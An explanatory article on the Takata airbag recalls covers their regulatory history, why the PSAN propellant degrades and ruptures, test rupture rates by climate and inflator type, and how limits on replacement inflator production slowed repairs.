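# The Takata airbag recall and the limits set by replacement supply

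## What was recalled, and how a vehicle recall works

The Takata airbag recalls are a series of vehicle recalls that began in the United States in November 2008 and were still growing at the end of 2026. They concern the inflator, the metal canister that burns propellant to fill an airbag with gas. Some inflators made by the Japanese supplier Takata can rupture, or burst under excess pressure, when the airbag deploys and throw metal fragments at the people in the front seats. About 67 million Takata inflators were recalled in the United States, in the largest vehicle recall in the country's history. Manufacturers could not make replacements for all of them at once, so many owners kept driving for months or years with a recalled inflator.

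In a crash, the car's electronics send a signal to the airbag module, a unit in the steering wheel or the dashboard that holds the folded bag and its inflator. The inflator ignites its propellant, and the bag fills within about a twentieth of a second, according to SlashGear's *One Of The Worst Automotive Recalls In History Affected Over 100 Million*. Inflators are not interchangeable. They have to fit small and unusual spaces, and each has to match the size and performance requirements of its module and its vehicle, according to NHTSA's *Coordinated Remedy Order With Annex A; Coordinated Remedy Program Proceeding* (2015). (NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator that oversees vehicle recalls.)

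Takata, a textile and seat belt maker founded in 1933, started making airbags in 1988 and held about a fifth of the airbag market by 2014. Most of its inflators used phase-stabilized ammonium nitrate (PSAN), a propellant that degrades over years of heat and humidity until it can burn too fast. Because so many carmakers bought these inflators, nineteen of them eventually had to run recalls in the United States.

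### The steps of a US recall

An American recall does not take the vehicle away from its owner. It obliges the manufacturer to offer a free repair, in roughly these steps:

1. The manufacturer or NHTSA determines that a vehicle or a piece of equipment creates an unreasonable safety risk or fails a minimum safety standard. The manufacturer files a defect information report with the agency, and this filing starts the recall.
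2. The manufacturer notifies owners of the defect and of how to have it remedied.
3. The manufacturer provides the remedy free of charge, within a reasonable time.
4. If the repairs are going too slowly, NHTSA can order the manufacturer to accelerate them, under 49 U.S.C. 30120, the section of the federal vehicle safety law that deals with remedies.

Because carmakers bought the inflators from Takata, both had to file reports. Takata filed for the inflators, and each carmaker then filed for the vehicles that contained them. A manufacturer can also petition NHTSA for an exemption by arguing that the defect is inconsequential to safety. General Motors, Ford and Mazda each did so for some of their Takata inflators, but NHTSA denied their petitions.

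NHTSA first used its power to accelerate a recall in 2015, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2016), its parent department. To do so, it made three findings about the carmakers' repair programs: that there was a risk of serious injury or death without acceleration, that the carmakers could reasonably speed up repairs by finding more sources of replacement parts, and that they were otherwise unlikely to finish within a reasonable time. NHTSA could make the second finding because other companies produced inflators close enough to Takata's to be adapted. If no other company had been able to make a part that fit, an order to speed up repairs would probably have achieved little.

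### From a few thousand Hondas to a national recall

Honda started the first recall of a rupturing Takata inflator on November 11, 2008. It covered 3,940 cars, according to SlashGear. Honda and Takata attributed the problem to a propellant press at Takata's plant in Moses Lake, Washington, so only parts made with propellant from that press seemed to be at risk. But Takata's records for the parts contained discrepancies, and the theory of the cause kept changing. Honda widened the recall several times between 2009 and 2011.

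These first recalls concerned driver-side inflators. On April 11, 2013, Takata began the first recall of passenger-side inflators, which affected about 3.6 million cars made by BMW, Honda, Mazda, Nissan and Toyota. The suspected causes were again manufacturing problems. Workers might have switched off a press's automatic rejection of bad parts, and some propellant at the plant in Monclova, Mexico, might have been exposed to moisture. Either problem would have affected only a limited batch of inflators, and the companies limited the recalls accordingly.

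Then inflators outside the recalled batches started to rupture. Between August 2013 and April 2014, NHTSA received three complaints from owners whose vehicles were not under recall. Takata confirmed those three ruptures in late May 2014 and reported three more. All six had happened in Florida and Puerto Rico, in vehicles with long exposure to heat and humidity, which pointed to climate and age rather than one faulty press.

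On June 10, 2014, at NHTSA's urging, Takata and the carmakers agreed to replace inflators in Florida, Hawaii, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands through "field actions" rather than formal recalls. The replacements were meant partly to reduce the risk and partly to collect used inflators for testing. NHTSA opened an investigation the next day. Between October and December, it had the companies convert the field actions into recalls, some still limited to humid regions.

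After a driver-side inflator failed in a vehicle outside the regional recall area, NHTSA demanded on November 18, 2014 that the five carmakers concerned act nationwide. They began national campaigns in December. On November 26, NHTSA also demanded defect information reports from Takata for the driver-side inflators, which Takata declined to provide on December 2.

On May 18, 2015, six and a half years after Honda's first recall, Takata conceded in four defect information reports that certain types of its PSAN inflators had defects that posed an unreasonable risk to safety. Twelve vehicle manufacturers filed their own reports between May 13 and June 24. At the time, *U.S. Department of Transportation Announces Steps to Address Takata Air Bag Defects* (2015) put the number of vehicles to be recalled at nearly 34 million. By November NHTSA counted about 19 million vehicles with 23 million inflators,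 so the first figure was presumably too high.

### The 2015 orders and the division of labor

On November 3, 2015, NHTSA took over coordinating the repairs through a consent order that Takata accepted and the Coordinated Remedy Order, which bound Takata and the twelve vehicle manufacturers. In an ordinary recall, each manufacturer runs its own program at its own pace. NHTSA judged that process inadequate when twelve manufacturers were competing for the same scarce parts.

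Takata continued to make inflators and replacement kits, tested inflators recovered from repaired vehicles, and had to cooperate with NHTSA to speed up the work. The carmakers did most of the practical work. They had to find enough remedy parts (replacement inflators, or kits containing one), partly from Takata's competitors, supply them to their dealers, reach the owners, and submit a plan within 90 days for getting as many vehicles repaired as possible. Each carmaker sorted its own recalled vehicles by risk. NHTSA reviewed these lists, found them generally reasonable, and wrote the resulting priority groups into its order. It also set deadlines for parts supply and for completion, to define the "reasonable time" in the law, and kept the right to change the groups and the deadlines.

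The orders also created an Independent Monitor to review the progress of the repair program. Takata paid for the Monitor, but the Monitor reported to NHTSA, and Takata and the carmakers had a duty to cooperate. The Monitor could make recommendations but had no power to decide. NHTSA was to receive the relevant information with each recommendation, including any that counted against it. According to NHTSA's *The State of the Takata Recalls* (2017), much of the Monitor's advice dealt with how carmakers should contact owners, forecast repairs and work with dealers.

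### The expansion of 2016 and Takata's bankruptcy

In May 2016 NHTSA confirmed the finding of three independent investigations that the inflators ruptured because time, moisture and fluctuating high temperatures together degrade the propellant. If that was right, the recall could no longer be limited to particular plants, production dates or states. The U.S. Department of Transportation announced that Takata would declare another 35 to 40 million inflators defective in five phases up to December 2019, bringing the total from 28.8 million to between 64 and 69 million. The expansion included every Takata PSAN frontal inflator without a desiccant, the drying agent that Takata had added to later models. For inflators with a desiccant, Takata had to prove that they were safe or recall them as well.

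In January 2017, Takata agreed to plead guilty to US criminal charges and pay $1 billion, including $850 million in compensation for carmakers. On June 25, 2017, it filed for bankruptcy in the United States and Japan, with many millions of replacement inflators still to be made. Its competitor Key Safety Systems bought most of the business for about $1.6 billion and took the name Joyson Safety Systems when the sale closed in April 2018.

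The recall kept growing on the 2016 schedule. The counts below come from the 2015 order, the 2016 announcement, NHTSA's statement of November 2017, a later NHTSA overview, and NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021).

| Date | US inflators under recall | US vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | about 23 million | about 19 million |
| May 2016 | 28.8 million | no count given |
| November 2017 | about 46 million | about 34 million |
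| 2018 | about 50 million | about 37 million |
| 2019 | about 56 million | about 41.6 million |
| 2020 | about 61 million | "tens of millions" |
| January 2021 | about 67 million | "tens of millions" |

### Inflators are not vehicles

Many vehicles have two recalled inflators, one for the driver and one for the front passenger, so the number of recalled inflators is not the number of recalled vehicles. News reports often confuse the two. Claims Journal (2024), The Business Times' *Honda, Toyota recall 1.6 million vehicles over Takata airbag rupture risk*, and SlashGear all give the US total as 67 million vehicles. Potter's *Honda And Toyota Recall 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Risk* correctly reports NHTSA's figure as 67 million airbags.

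NHTSA has not published an exact count of the vehicles that contained the 67 million recalled inflators. Its figures from 2017 to 2019 work out to about 1.35 inflators per vehicle. If that ratio still held in 2021, the recalls covered roughly 50 million US vehicles.

The worldwide total is less certain. The usual figure is more than 100 million vehicles, but sources often include the mistaken 67 million in that total, so it may well contain the same error.

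The 67 million figure is best read as a round number rather than a running total. NHTSA reached it at the start of January 2021. Later that month it refused Ford's petition, which meant a recall of driver airbags in about 2.7 million more vehicles, yet it still gave "approximately 67 million" in 2026. NHTSA's *Takata Recall Spotlight* separately lists a smaller recall from late 2019. That recall covers a different kind of Takata inflator, the non-azide driver inflator, which can either explode or fail to fill the bag properly.

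### Deaths and injuries

According to NHTSA's *Consumer Alert*, the agency had confirmed 28 deaths in the United States by February 2026, and at least 400 people had reportedly been injured. Even a minor crash can cause an inflator to rupture. In 2015 NHTSA described injuries that included cuts to the face and neck, broken facial bones and loss of eyesight, and one in ten of the people in the driver's seat when an inflator ruptured had died.

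Only seven of the 28 known US deaths had been confirmed when NHTSA took charge of the repairs with its November 2015 order. The count was ten in May 2016 and eighteen in January 2021. Some of the three quarters confirmed after the order may have happened before it, because confirmation can take years. The 28th death, for example, resulted from a 2018 crash in Alabama, and NHTSA confirmed it in September 2024 from new information supplied by Honda.

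There is no reliable worldwide death toll. Automotive World's *Takata airbag debacle refuses to die* gives 38 deaths as of mid-2023, while SlashGear, two years later, gives 36. Both must be too low, because the deaths reported in France and the United States alone total 48. In December 2025, CNews' *Airbags Takata* (2025) reported 20 deaths in France, 18 of them in its overseas territories, and the United States has had 28. By November 2026, France-Guyane's *Airbags Takata* (2026) reported more than 20 French deaths in about 50 accidents. Honda has linked six more deaths in Malaysia to the inflators, which would bring the total to at least the mid-fifties. The countries may use different standards of proof, so this total is only indicative.

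### The position at the end of 2026

By January 2021, about 50 million of the 67 million US inflators had been repaired or "otherwise accounted for", leaving 17 million. More recent figures count vehicles rather than inflators. Dealership Guy's *Nearly 5 million vehicles need Takata airbags replaced*, which uses data from the vehicle-history company CARFAX, put the number of vehicles still on US roads with a defective inflator at more than 4.8 million in 2026. About 225,000 of the unrepaired vehicles were from FCA, the maker of Chrysler, Dodge, Jeep and Ram, which told their owners in February not to drive them.

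France started addressing the problem later and is further from finishing. At the start of June 2026, garages there had repaired a little over 1.7 million vehicles and had a little over 1.3 million left to repair, according to Caradisiac's *Airbags Takata* (2026). That is about 3 million in total, compared with the 2.3 million originally thought to be affected. In November, investigators searched the premises of the carmaker Stellantis and of Joyson's French subsidiary as part of a judicial inquiry in Paris.

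Honda and Toyota were still filing new US recalls that month, covering about 1.12 million vehicles whose inflators did contain a desiccant. On December 1 Eric Green, the trustee of the fund that compensates Takata's victims, wrote to officials in 56 US states and territories. According to EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion* (2026), he asked them to require owners to complete recall repairs when they renew a registration, have a vehicle inspected or transfer ownership.

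## Why the inflators burst, and why delay raises the risk

Takata's inflators rupture because moisture and years of daily heating make their propellant porous. When the airbag deploys, hot gas enters the pores, too much propellant burns at once, and the pressure breaks the steel canister. The damage takes six to nine years to become dangerous in hot, humid places and up to 25 years in cool, dry ones. A recalled inflator therefore becomes more dangerous while its owner waits for a replacement.

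### The propellant

Each inflator contains two propellants, both pressed from powder into solid pieces such as tablets or wafers. A small booster charge, which Takata called 3110, ignites the main PSAN charge, which it called 2004. In the PSAN, ammonium nitrate supplies the oxygen, an organic salt is the fuel, and clay modifies the burning, according to Takata (2016). The pieces normally burn in layers from the outside in, so engineers can control how fast the pieces produce gas by choosing their shape.

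Plain ammonium nitrate would not last long in a car because its crystals change form and density at certain temperatures, including −18°C and 55°C, and repeated swelling and shrinking could break up the tablets. Takata prevented this by adding 10 percent potassium nitrate by weight, which made the propellant "phase-stabilized." Takata tested propellant from thousands of returned inflators and found no loss of stabilization. But the additive does not protect against moisture, which ammonium nitrate readily absorbs and dissolves in.

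### How the propellant becomes porous

First, water vapor slowly enters the inflator through the rubber O-ring, the igniter and the tape that covers the gas outlets. Orbital ATK's *Takata Inflator Rupture Root Cause Summary Report* (2016) identifies the O-ring of the passenger inflators as the greatest concern. Takata closed these inflators with a crimp that overlapped the O-ring's seat. At the largest crimp diameter Takata's engineers allowed, 52.65 mm, the O-ring might not be squeezed at all, and many inflators exceeded that limit.

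For the first few years, the booster absorbs most of the water, acting as a desiccant. But it can hold only so much, and it releases some when heated. In the experiments reviewed in *Expert Report of Harold R. Blomquist, Ph.D*, the main propellant gained very little moisture until the booster held about 2 percent of its own weight in water, then absorbed water faster.

When daily heating raises the inflator above roughly 50 to 65°C, moisture passes from the booster into the main PSAN propellant, and it moves back as the inflator cools. Heat and humidity do more damage together than either does alone because humid air supplies the water and strong sun heats the dashboard enough to drive it into the main propellant. Constant heat tends to dry the main propellant out instead.

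Once the main propellant contains more than about 0.1 to 0.2 percent water, each cycle changes its structure slightly. Small crystals of ammonium nitrate disappear and larger ones grow in their place, a process similar to Ostwald ripening. The gaps between the crystals widen and join into channels. The wafers also grow in diameter, which investigators could measure with a CT scan without opening the inflator.

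The desiccant that Takata added to later models protects the propellant by absorbing water, as the booster does, but it was designed to do so. It can delay the damage until it can absorb no more water, so the open question is how long these inflators last. TK Global, Takata's successor for PSAN matters after the bankruptcy, therefore defined their "safety" as the absence of age-related degradation beyond a critical level.

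### Why the pressure runs away

The speed at which a solid propellant burns depends on the pressure around it. Orbital ATK uses the standard formula, St. Robert's law:

r = a × P^n

Here r is the burning rate, P is the pressure, and a and n are constants for the propellant. The amount of gas produced each second is proportional to r multiplied by the burning surface, S. Gas escapes through the vents at a rate roughly proportional to P. The pressure settles where production equals escape, that is, where S × P^n is proportional to P. Solving for the pressure gives:

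P is proportional to S^(1/(1 − n))

Because n lies between 0 and 1, the exponent is greater than 1, and pressure rises faster than the burning surface area. Orbital ATK measured n at about 0.5 for new propellant near the normal peak pressure. At n = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so doubling the burning surface area quadruples the pressure.

According to Blomquist, a normal deployment peaks at around 40 megapascals, while inflators with damaged propellant burst at 80 to 100. By the formula, a burning surface only 41 to 58 percent larger than normal would produce those pressures. In one test of damaged propellant in a closed vessel, the burning surface suddenly increased 4.75-fold about 20 milliseconds after ignition. The formula is a simplification, because a deployment is too short for the pressure to settle fully, but an increase of that size leaves no realistic safety margin.

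Porous propellant may also have a higher n. Experiments at Orbital ATK and Pennsylvania State University showed that the burning rate of low-density propellant can rise more steeply at high pressure, and Orbital ATK calculated that raising n from 0.5 to 0.8 was enough to cause a rupture. When n is 0.8, the exponent in the formula is 5, so 15 to 20 percent more surface area would raise the pressure from 40 megapascals to between 80 and 100.

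This can happen only if gas can enter the pores. Orbital ATK calculated that sealed pores would add too little surface to burst an inflator. It then measured the wafers' density from their outer dimensions and again with a gas that could fill any open pores. As the wafers widened, the density based on dimensions fell while the density measured with gas hardly changed, so gas must have been able to enter most of the new pores. X-ray films showed that, as a result, wafer fragments burned internally before a rupture, whereas in a normal deployment they shrank from the outside.

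Investigators still disagreed about what happened to the walls between the pores. Exponent, an engineering consultancy hired by Honda, thought that the pressure burst them. Blomquist suggested that heat might instead ignite many of them at once. Either process would produce the same jump in pressure.

The decline in safety is also hard to notice early. In Takata's tests, peak pressure fell slightly as the wafers widened, then dangerous pressures appeared suddenly once the damage passed a threshold. So an inflator could perform normally in a test after years of degradation and still be close to failing.

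### How investigators found the cause

In its November 2015 order, NHTSA wrote that the root cause was unknown and might never be definitively determined. Within five months, three research groups had briefed the agency and broadly agreed on the cause.

Orbital ATK, a rocket and propellant company, investigated the ruptures for the Independent Testing Coalition, a group of ten carmakers. Over thirteen months and more than 20,000 hours, its team examined over 50 possible causes and contributors using statistics, computer models and laboratory tests. It concluded that a rupture required three conditions together: phase-stabilized ammonium nitrate (PSAN) propellant without a desiccant, long exposure to repeated high temperatures in the presence of moisture, and an inflator that did not keep moisture out. The vehicle model also affected the risk. The team found no rupture in which the pressure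 had followed its normal course, so a weak canister did not explain the ruptures.

Takata hired the Fraunhofer Institute for Chemical Technology, a German laboratory. Fraunhofer first looked for chemical decay. Propellant from 20 returned inflators released an average of 4,322 joules per gram, compared with 4,321 for new propellant, and other tests showed no significant chemical change. Fraunhofer then burned samples in a closed vessel and identified the porous burning. With a similar device, Takata found that a degraded wafer burned about 60 percent faster than a normal one, averaged over a wide range of pressures.

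Blomquist, a chemist who had developed a PSAN propellant for the rival airbag maker TRW, reviewed all the research for NHTSA and judged it sound. Laboratories had reproduced the pores by moistening propellant and repeatedly heating and cooling it, although the damage did not exactly match that in inflators from real cars.

The groups all relied on Takata's data for much of their work, so they were not fully independent of one another. But Takata and the carmakers had opposing financial interests, which makes their agreement more convincing.

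They disagreed more about how much of the fault lay in manufacturing. Takata called the problem an unanticipated sensitivity to the environment that the industry's standard tests could not reveal. This has some support, because a typical humidity test drove only about a fortieth as much moisture into an inflator as years on the road did, and the standard helium leak test did not detect the slow diffusion that let in most of the water. However, the oversized crimps that Orbital ATK found did not meet Takata's own specifications.

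### Years to failure by climate

Exponent built a computer model to estimate how long the damage takes. The model uses local weather and the inflator's properties to add up the moisture that moves into and out of the space around the main propellant. Tests suggested that abnormal burning becomes possible once this running total reaches 8 percent of the propellant's weight. NHTSA used the results to divide the country into three zones.

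| Zone | Years until risk of rupture | Cities in the model |
|---|---|---|
| A: hot and humid | 6 to 9 | Miami 8.3, Houston 9.0 |
| B: moderate | 10 to 15 | Phoenix 11.8, Washington, DC 12.6 |
| C: cooler and drier | 15 to 25 | Detroit 14.5, Denver 19.1 |

These ranges come from Blomquist. NHTSA's *May 2016 Takata Recall Expansion* (2016) gives 15 to 20 years for Zone C. The city figures assume that the propellant left the factory with at most 0.05 percent moisture. Takata's earlier specification allowed 0.12 percent, and at that level the time falls to 6.4 years in Miami and 7.6 in Houston.

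Exponent ran the model only for the PSPI-L, the passenger-side type with the highest rupture rate. For that type in the humid region, test ruptures first appeared in the ninth year, close to the model's estimate. Most other types probably last longer, but Blomquist gives no separate estimates for them.

### Rupture rates in tests

In its laboratories, Takata deployed inflators from repaired cars and counted how many burst. By May 2016 it had tested about 245,000, of which 660, or 0.27 percent, had ruptured. Almost all of them were more than eight years old, so the average cannot be applied to newer inflators.

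Inflators from more humid climates ruptured far more often. Takata sorted the inflators into four humidity zones, based on where the car had been repaired. The rupture rate was 0.58 percent in the most humid zone, 0.056 percent in the next, 0.033 percent in the third and zero in the driest. Takata did not give the number tested in each zone. Rates also differed within Florida. Orbital ATK compared PSPI-L inflators from a single vehicle model and found that 8.5 percent of those from Broward County, in the south, ruptured, against 1.6 percent of those from Duval County, in the north.

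Burst rates also varied by inflator type. In May 2015, Gardner Web's *Takata Details Results of Airbag Inflator Failure Tests* reported that 0.9 percent of 30,800 inflators had burst. The rates ranged from 0.07 percent for three driver-side variants to 2.2 percent for one passenger-side design. The same inflator could also perform very differently in different cars, as the table shows. Some cars heat their inflators more than others, although differences in age may explain part of the gap.

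| Inflators tested | Ruptures / tests | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types, to May 2016 | 660 / about 245,000 | 0.27% | Takata |
| PSPI-L, variant FD, vehicle A | 188 / 6,452 | 2.91% | Orbital ATK |
| PSPI-L, variant FD, vehicle C | 0 / 9,264 | 0% | Orbital ATK |
| PSPI-L, variant JD, vehicle A | 151 / 13,862 | 1.09% | Orbital ATK |
| PSPI-L, variant JD, vehicle G | 14 / 30,190 | 0.05% | Orbital ATK |
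| PSPI-L, one model, Broward County | 55 / 645 | 8.5% | Orbital ATK |
| PSPI-L, one model, Duval County | 3 / 192 | 1.6% | Orbital ATK |

With rates this low, a small test can easily miss a real danger. Takata (2014) reported no ruptures among 360 driver-side inflators in November 2014, shortly before the company refused to declare such inflators defective. If the true rate was 0.07 percent, a sample of that size had a nearly 80 percent chance of containing no ruptures.

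Larger samples could also miss the risk of rupture. Takata had tested 1,900 driver-side inflators of the SDI type from the humid region without a rupture, according to NHTSA's *Third Amendment to the Coordinated Remedy Order With Annex A* (2016). Then, on December 22, 2015, an SDI inflator killed the driver of a 2006 Ford Ranger in South Carolina. Even 1,900 tests without a rupture cannot rule out a rate of about one in 600. Ordinary aging may not have been the only cause of the South Carolina rupture, because NHTSA says later tests also found a manufacturing defect in certain 2006 Rangers. Takata began a recall of another driver-side type, the PSDI-5, in January 2016 after four ruptures in 1,995 tests.

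The highest published rupture rate is for driver-side inflators in certain Honda and Acura cars from model years 2001 to 2003. NHTSA's *New Test Data on Subset of Takata Air Bag Inflators Shows Substantially* (2016) reported laboratory rupture rates "as high as 50 percent." At that time, eight of the ten confirmed US deaths had occurred in these cars, and about 313,000 of them remained unrepaired. The inflators had a manufacturing defect in addition to the effects of age. Honda said that the tested units came from Florida and had been in cars for 14 to 16 years. Neither NHTSA nor Honda gave the number tested, so the precision of the 50 percent figure is unknown, and it should not be applied to Takata inflators in general.

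These rates are all per deployment, and a driver deciding whether to keep using a recalled car also has to consider the protection the airbag usually provides.

### What the aging process means for supply

A shortage of remedy parts is more serious because the risk rises during the wait. Every month adds heat cycles and moisture, and more inflators pass the threshold. On Exponent's central figures, a car built in 2004 with a PSPI-L inflator would reach the threshold in about 2012 if kept in Miami, 2016 in Washington and 2023 in Denver. When NHTSA issued its order in November 2015, the Miami car would have been about three years past the threshold, the Washington car would have had about a year left, and the Denver car more than seven.

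These differences gave NHTSA some flexibility in managing the shortage. In May 2016 it concluded that properly made inflators posed no unreasonable risk until they had degraded to a certain level, so it could spread the new recalls over several years and rank vehicles by age and climate. But the extra time helped only if manufacturers kept producing replacements fast enough. Any delay in the humid states left the most dangerous inflators in use, while inflators elsewhere continued to age.

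A new inflator of the old design is much safer than the one it replaces because its propellant has not had time to degrade, which is why NHTSA accepted such inflators as an interim remedy. The earliest ruptures that investigators attributed to aging alone came after about seven years. Takata knew of a few ruptures in younger inflators, which it traced to mistakes such as a wrong component or too much propellant. A correctly built replacement could therefore protect a driver in Miami for roughly six to eight years after it was made, and a driver in Denver for considerably longer, before it too had to be replaced.

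## How many replacement inflators could be made

In October 2014 Takata could make about 85,000 replacement kits a week. A year later it expected to ship 2.8 million in a single month, mainly because its competitors had started to supply inflators for the kits. That was still too few to end the shortage quickly, because about 18 million recalled inflators in the United States had not yet been replaced. Other countries needed kits too, and a kit for one car model did not fit another.

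### Output in 2014 and 2015

A kit contains a new inflator and the brackets, fasteners and other parts that hold it in the car's existing airbag module. Takata assembled the kits and could use its own inflators or a competitor's, so its output of kits could grow faster than its output of inflators. NHTSA published the figures below in its November 2015 order, using Takata's reports. The table converts weekly figures into monthly ones.

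| Date | Kits per month | Takata's own inflators per month | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2014 | about 370,000 (85,000 a week) | not given | capacity |
| December 1, 2014 | about 390,000 (91,000 a week) | not given | capacity |
| January 26, 2015 | about 530,000 (122,000 a week) | not given | capacity |
| May 2015 | 1,167,000 | 730,000 | production |
| October 2015 | 2.8 million | 850,000 | plan |

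Three competitors, Autoliv, Daicel and ZF TRW (formerly TRW), supplied the other inflators. They planned to deliver more than 1.9 million in October 2015, about 70 percent of the total. In the autumn of 2014 carmakers were only beginning to approach other suppliers, so nearly all the kits at that time probably contained Takata inflators. If so, Takata's output of replacements a little more than doubled in a year, and its competitors accounted for about four fifths of the growth in kits.

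Forecasts changed quickly that year. In March 2015, Takata expected to reach about 900,000 kits a month by September, according to Automotive Fleet's *Takata Boosting Replacement Air Bag Production* (2015). In late May, FenderBender's *Efforts Being Made to Speed Up Takata Recall* (2015) put output at 500,000 a month and the September target at 1 million. NHTSA's output figure for May is more than twice FenderBender's. The lower figure is close to the January capacity, so it was probably a few months old.

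In July Takata forecast 1.9 million kits for October, but it later planned 2.8 million. NHTSA did not explain the difference. The July forecast may have counted only competitors' inflators, since adding 850,000 of Takata's own to 1.9 million gives 2.75 million, or about 2.8 million.

Takata remained essential even when it made less than a third of the inflators. Ridella's *Coordinated Remedy Program Proceeding*, an October 2015 talk by NHTSA's director of vehicle crashworthiness, describes Takata as the main clearing house for the kits, which received inflators from the other companies, assembled the kits and shipped them to the carmakers' parts centers. Dealers could then usually get a part from a regional center within about 48 hours. A stoppage at Takata would therefore have delayed many of its competitors' inflators too, which partly explains why its finances later became a safety problem.

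In June 2015, NHTSA questioned these three competitors and three other inflator makers, ARC Automotive, Key Safety Systems and Toyoda Gosei, about their capacity, expansion plans and existing contracts. The latter three were not among the suppliers of remedy parts that autumn. NHTSA also warned that Takata might supply fewer replacements, in which case its competitors would have to make up the difference.

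### Designing and testing a replacement

Inflators are not interchangeable, and Takata had sold several defective models, each with its own variants, so the replacement kits had to vary in the same way. Engineers could adapt another company's inflator to a Takata module, but they had to do this separately for each module, which Ridella pointed out took time.

Carmakers had raised the same difficulty a year earlier, when NHTSA asked them about alternative suppliers. Toyota told the agency in a November 2014 letter that suppliers needed at least a year to develop and produce a replacement inflator for a particular model, and possibly longer to tune it to a specific vehicle. Nissan considered it "not feasible" to buy from anyone but Takata, because another company's inflator would require re-engineering and validation testing to confirm that it was safe and reliable.

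Nissan's estimate was too pessimistic for the industry as a whole. Within a year, Takata's competitors were supplying most of the replacement inflators and had mostly finished adapting them, partly because engineers could modify some existing inflators instead of designing new ones. Toyota's estimate of a year or more was closer. In November 2015, NHTSA still expected that some carmakers would not have enough parts to start all of their repairs until the end of that year or early 2016.

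Testing replacements less to save time would have been unsafe, because an inflator that failed to fill the bag, or filled it too hard, would also be dangerous. Takata's quality control was also in doubt. NHTSA asked Takata both how fast it could expand production and what it was doing about process control and quality checks. In September and October 2015, two more Takata inflators of different types ruptured during tests, and Takata could not definitively explain why. NHTSA concluded that the company still had quality problems with its propellant. Faster production might have made those problems worse.

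### Building the production lines

Autoliv, a competitor of Takata, agreed on December 3, 2014 to supply replacements for Honda's US recall. It planned to add capacity in its existing factories and begin deliveries about six months later, according to Just Auto. That was fast for the industry, since Autoliv normally needed 18 to 30 months to get from an order to production, depending on the product and the customer.

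The low cost of adding capacity suggests that time limited production more than money did. Autoliv estimated that capacity for 15 million more inflators a year would cost $30 million to $50 million, according to Gardner Business Media's *Autoliv Will Make Millions of Replacement Airbag Inflators*. That is $2 to $3.30 for each inflator of annual capacity. At the same rate, factories able to make all 67 million US replacements in one year would have cost $134 million to $223 million, far less than the $850 million that Takata later agreed to pay carmakers in compensation. The comparison is crude, because Autoliv was expanding plants it already had and the estimate may leave out much of the engineering.

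Suppliers might also have hesitated to build production lines for temporary demand. In June 2015, NHTSA (2015) asked carmakers whether any supplier had been "unable or reluctant" to make replacements, and why. Autoliv, at least, had little financial reason to refuse. Its management told investors in January 2016 that the replacement business did not reduce its profit margin.

Even with factories and willing customers, Autoliv repeatedly changed its delivery plans:

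| Date of plan | Replacement inflators | Delivery period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | up to 25 million | 2015–2016 | 12.5 million |
| Before January 2016 | up to 20 million | 2015–2016 | 10 million |
| January 2016 | up to 20 million | 2015–2017 | 6.7 million |
| Mid-2016 | 30 million | 2015–2018 | 7.5 million |

The first plan comes from Gardner Business Media's *Autoliv to Supply 25 Million Replacements Airbag Inflators*, which also reported that Autoliv would spend roughly $50 million on its inflator plant in Utah. The last plan comes from Gardner Business Media's *Autoliv Profits Rise 9%* (2016). The total grew between early and mid-2016, but Autoliv spread the deliveries over more years, and its planned annual average stayed well below the original average.

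Autoliv (2016) explained the delay in its January earnings call. It had delivered about a third of the 20 million inflators in 2015, as planned, and the rest were due in 2016. But owners were bringing in different cars from those the carmakers had expected, so the carmakers needed different variants of the inflator. Much of Autoliv's capacity was set up for the wrong variants, so it had to install new tooling and validate the products again, much as it had when it first started production. It therefore postponed half of the 2016 deliveries to 2017. Chief executive Jan Carlson told an analyst that total demand for replacements had not fallen.

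### New cars and other countries

Inflator makers also had to keep supplying car factories, and forecasters expected world production of cars and other light vehicles to grow by about 3 percent in 2016. Autoliv was using about 85 percent of its capacity early that year, so it had limited room for extra work. That figure covers all its products, including seat belts and electronics, and the share for inflators may have been different.

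Takata's troubles added to the pressure on its competitors. In 2015 Autoliv won more than half of all new orders in passive safety, the part of the industry that makes airbags and seat belts. The cars would go into production two or three years later, but Autoliv had to start the engineering at once. Adapting inflators for the recall required the same kind of engineers, so the new orders probably left them less time for recall work.

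The 2.8 million kits planned for October 2015 had to cover repairs worldwide, and neither Takata nor NHTSA published the US share. By June 2015, Takata had produced about 8.9 million replacement inflators. By October 9, dealers had replaced about 5.3 million in the United States, based on the completion rate in Mays's *Takata Recall Update* (2015). So no more than about 60 percent of the inflators made by June could have been in American cars four months later. The rest had gone abroad or had not yet been installed.

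### The backlog

The backlog is the number of recalled inflators that nobody has replaced yet:

B = R − F

Here R is the number recalled so far and F is the number replaced. If manufacturers make s replacements a month and nothing else changes, the time needed to clear the backlog is:

T = B / s

On October 9, 2015, the number of recalled inflators in the United States, R, was 23.4 million. Dealers had replaced about 5.3 million of them (22.5 percent), which left a backlog of 18.1 million. The table shows how long it would take to make the replacements at different rates of production. Some rows use the full 23 million instead of the backlog, as NHTSA did in its estimate.

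| Inflators to replace | Replacements per month | Months needed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 million | 370,000 (Takata's capacity, October 2014) | 62 |
| 23 million | 850,000 (Takata's own inflators, October 2015) | 27 |
| 18.1 million | 850,000 | 21 |
| 23 million | 2.8 million (all suppliers, October 2015) | 8 |
| 18.1 million | 2.8 million | 6.5 |
| 67 million (US total by 2021) | 850,000 | 79 |
| 67 million | 2.8 million | 24 |

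Even at its planned rate for October 2015, Takata alone would have needed nearly two years to clear the US backlog and more than six and a half years to replace all the inflators eventually recalled. The same output figures suggest that, with its competitors also supplying replacements, the 2015 recall could have been over by the following summer.

Actual repairs were much slower than this simple calculation suggests. About 50 million US inflators had been replaced or otherwise accounted for by January 2021, up from 5.3 million in October 2015. That is an average of about 0.7 million a month, a quarter of the planned worldwide output. Part of the gap arose because many owners did not bring their cars in even when parts were available. But the calculation also leaves out several limits on supply, each of which makes the real time longer.

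The calculation assumes that every kit goes to the United States. If only half of the planned 2.8 million kits a month went there, supplying 18.1 million would take 13 months instead of 6.5, and supplying 67 million would take 48. NHTSA seems to have expected a similar pace, since it gave carmakers until the end of 2016 to obtain enough parts for all the first repairs. Supplying 18.1 million kits by then would have required about 1.3 million a month, a little under half of the planned output.

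Carmakers had recalled roughly 100 million Takata inflators worldwide by mid-2016, according to Gardner Business Media. At the worldwide production rate of 2.8 million a month, replacing that many would take about three years.

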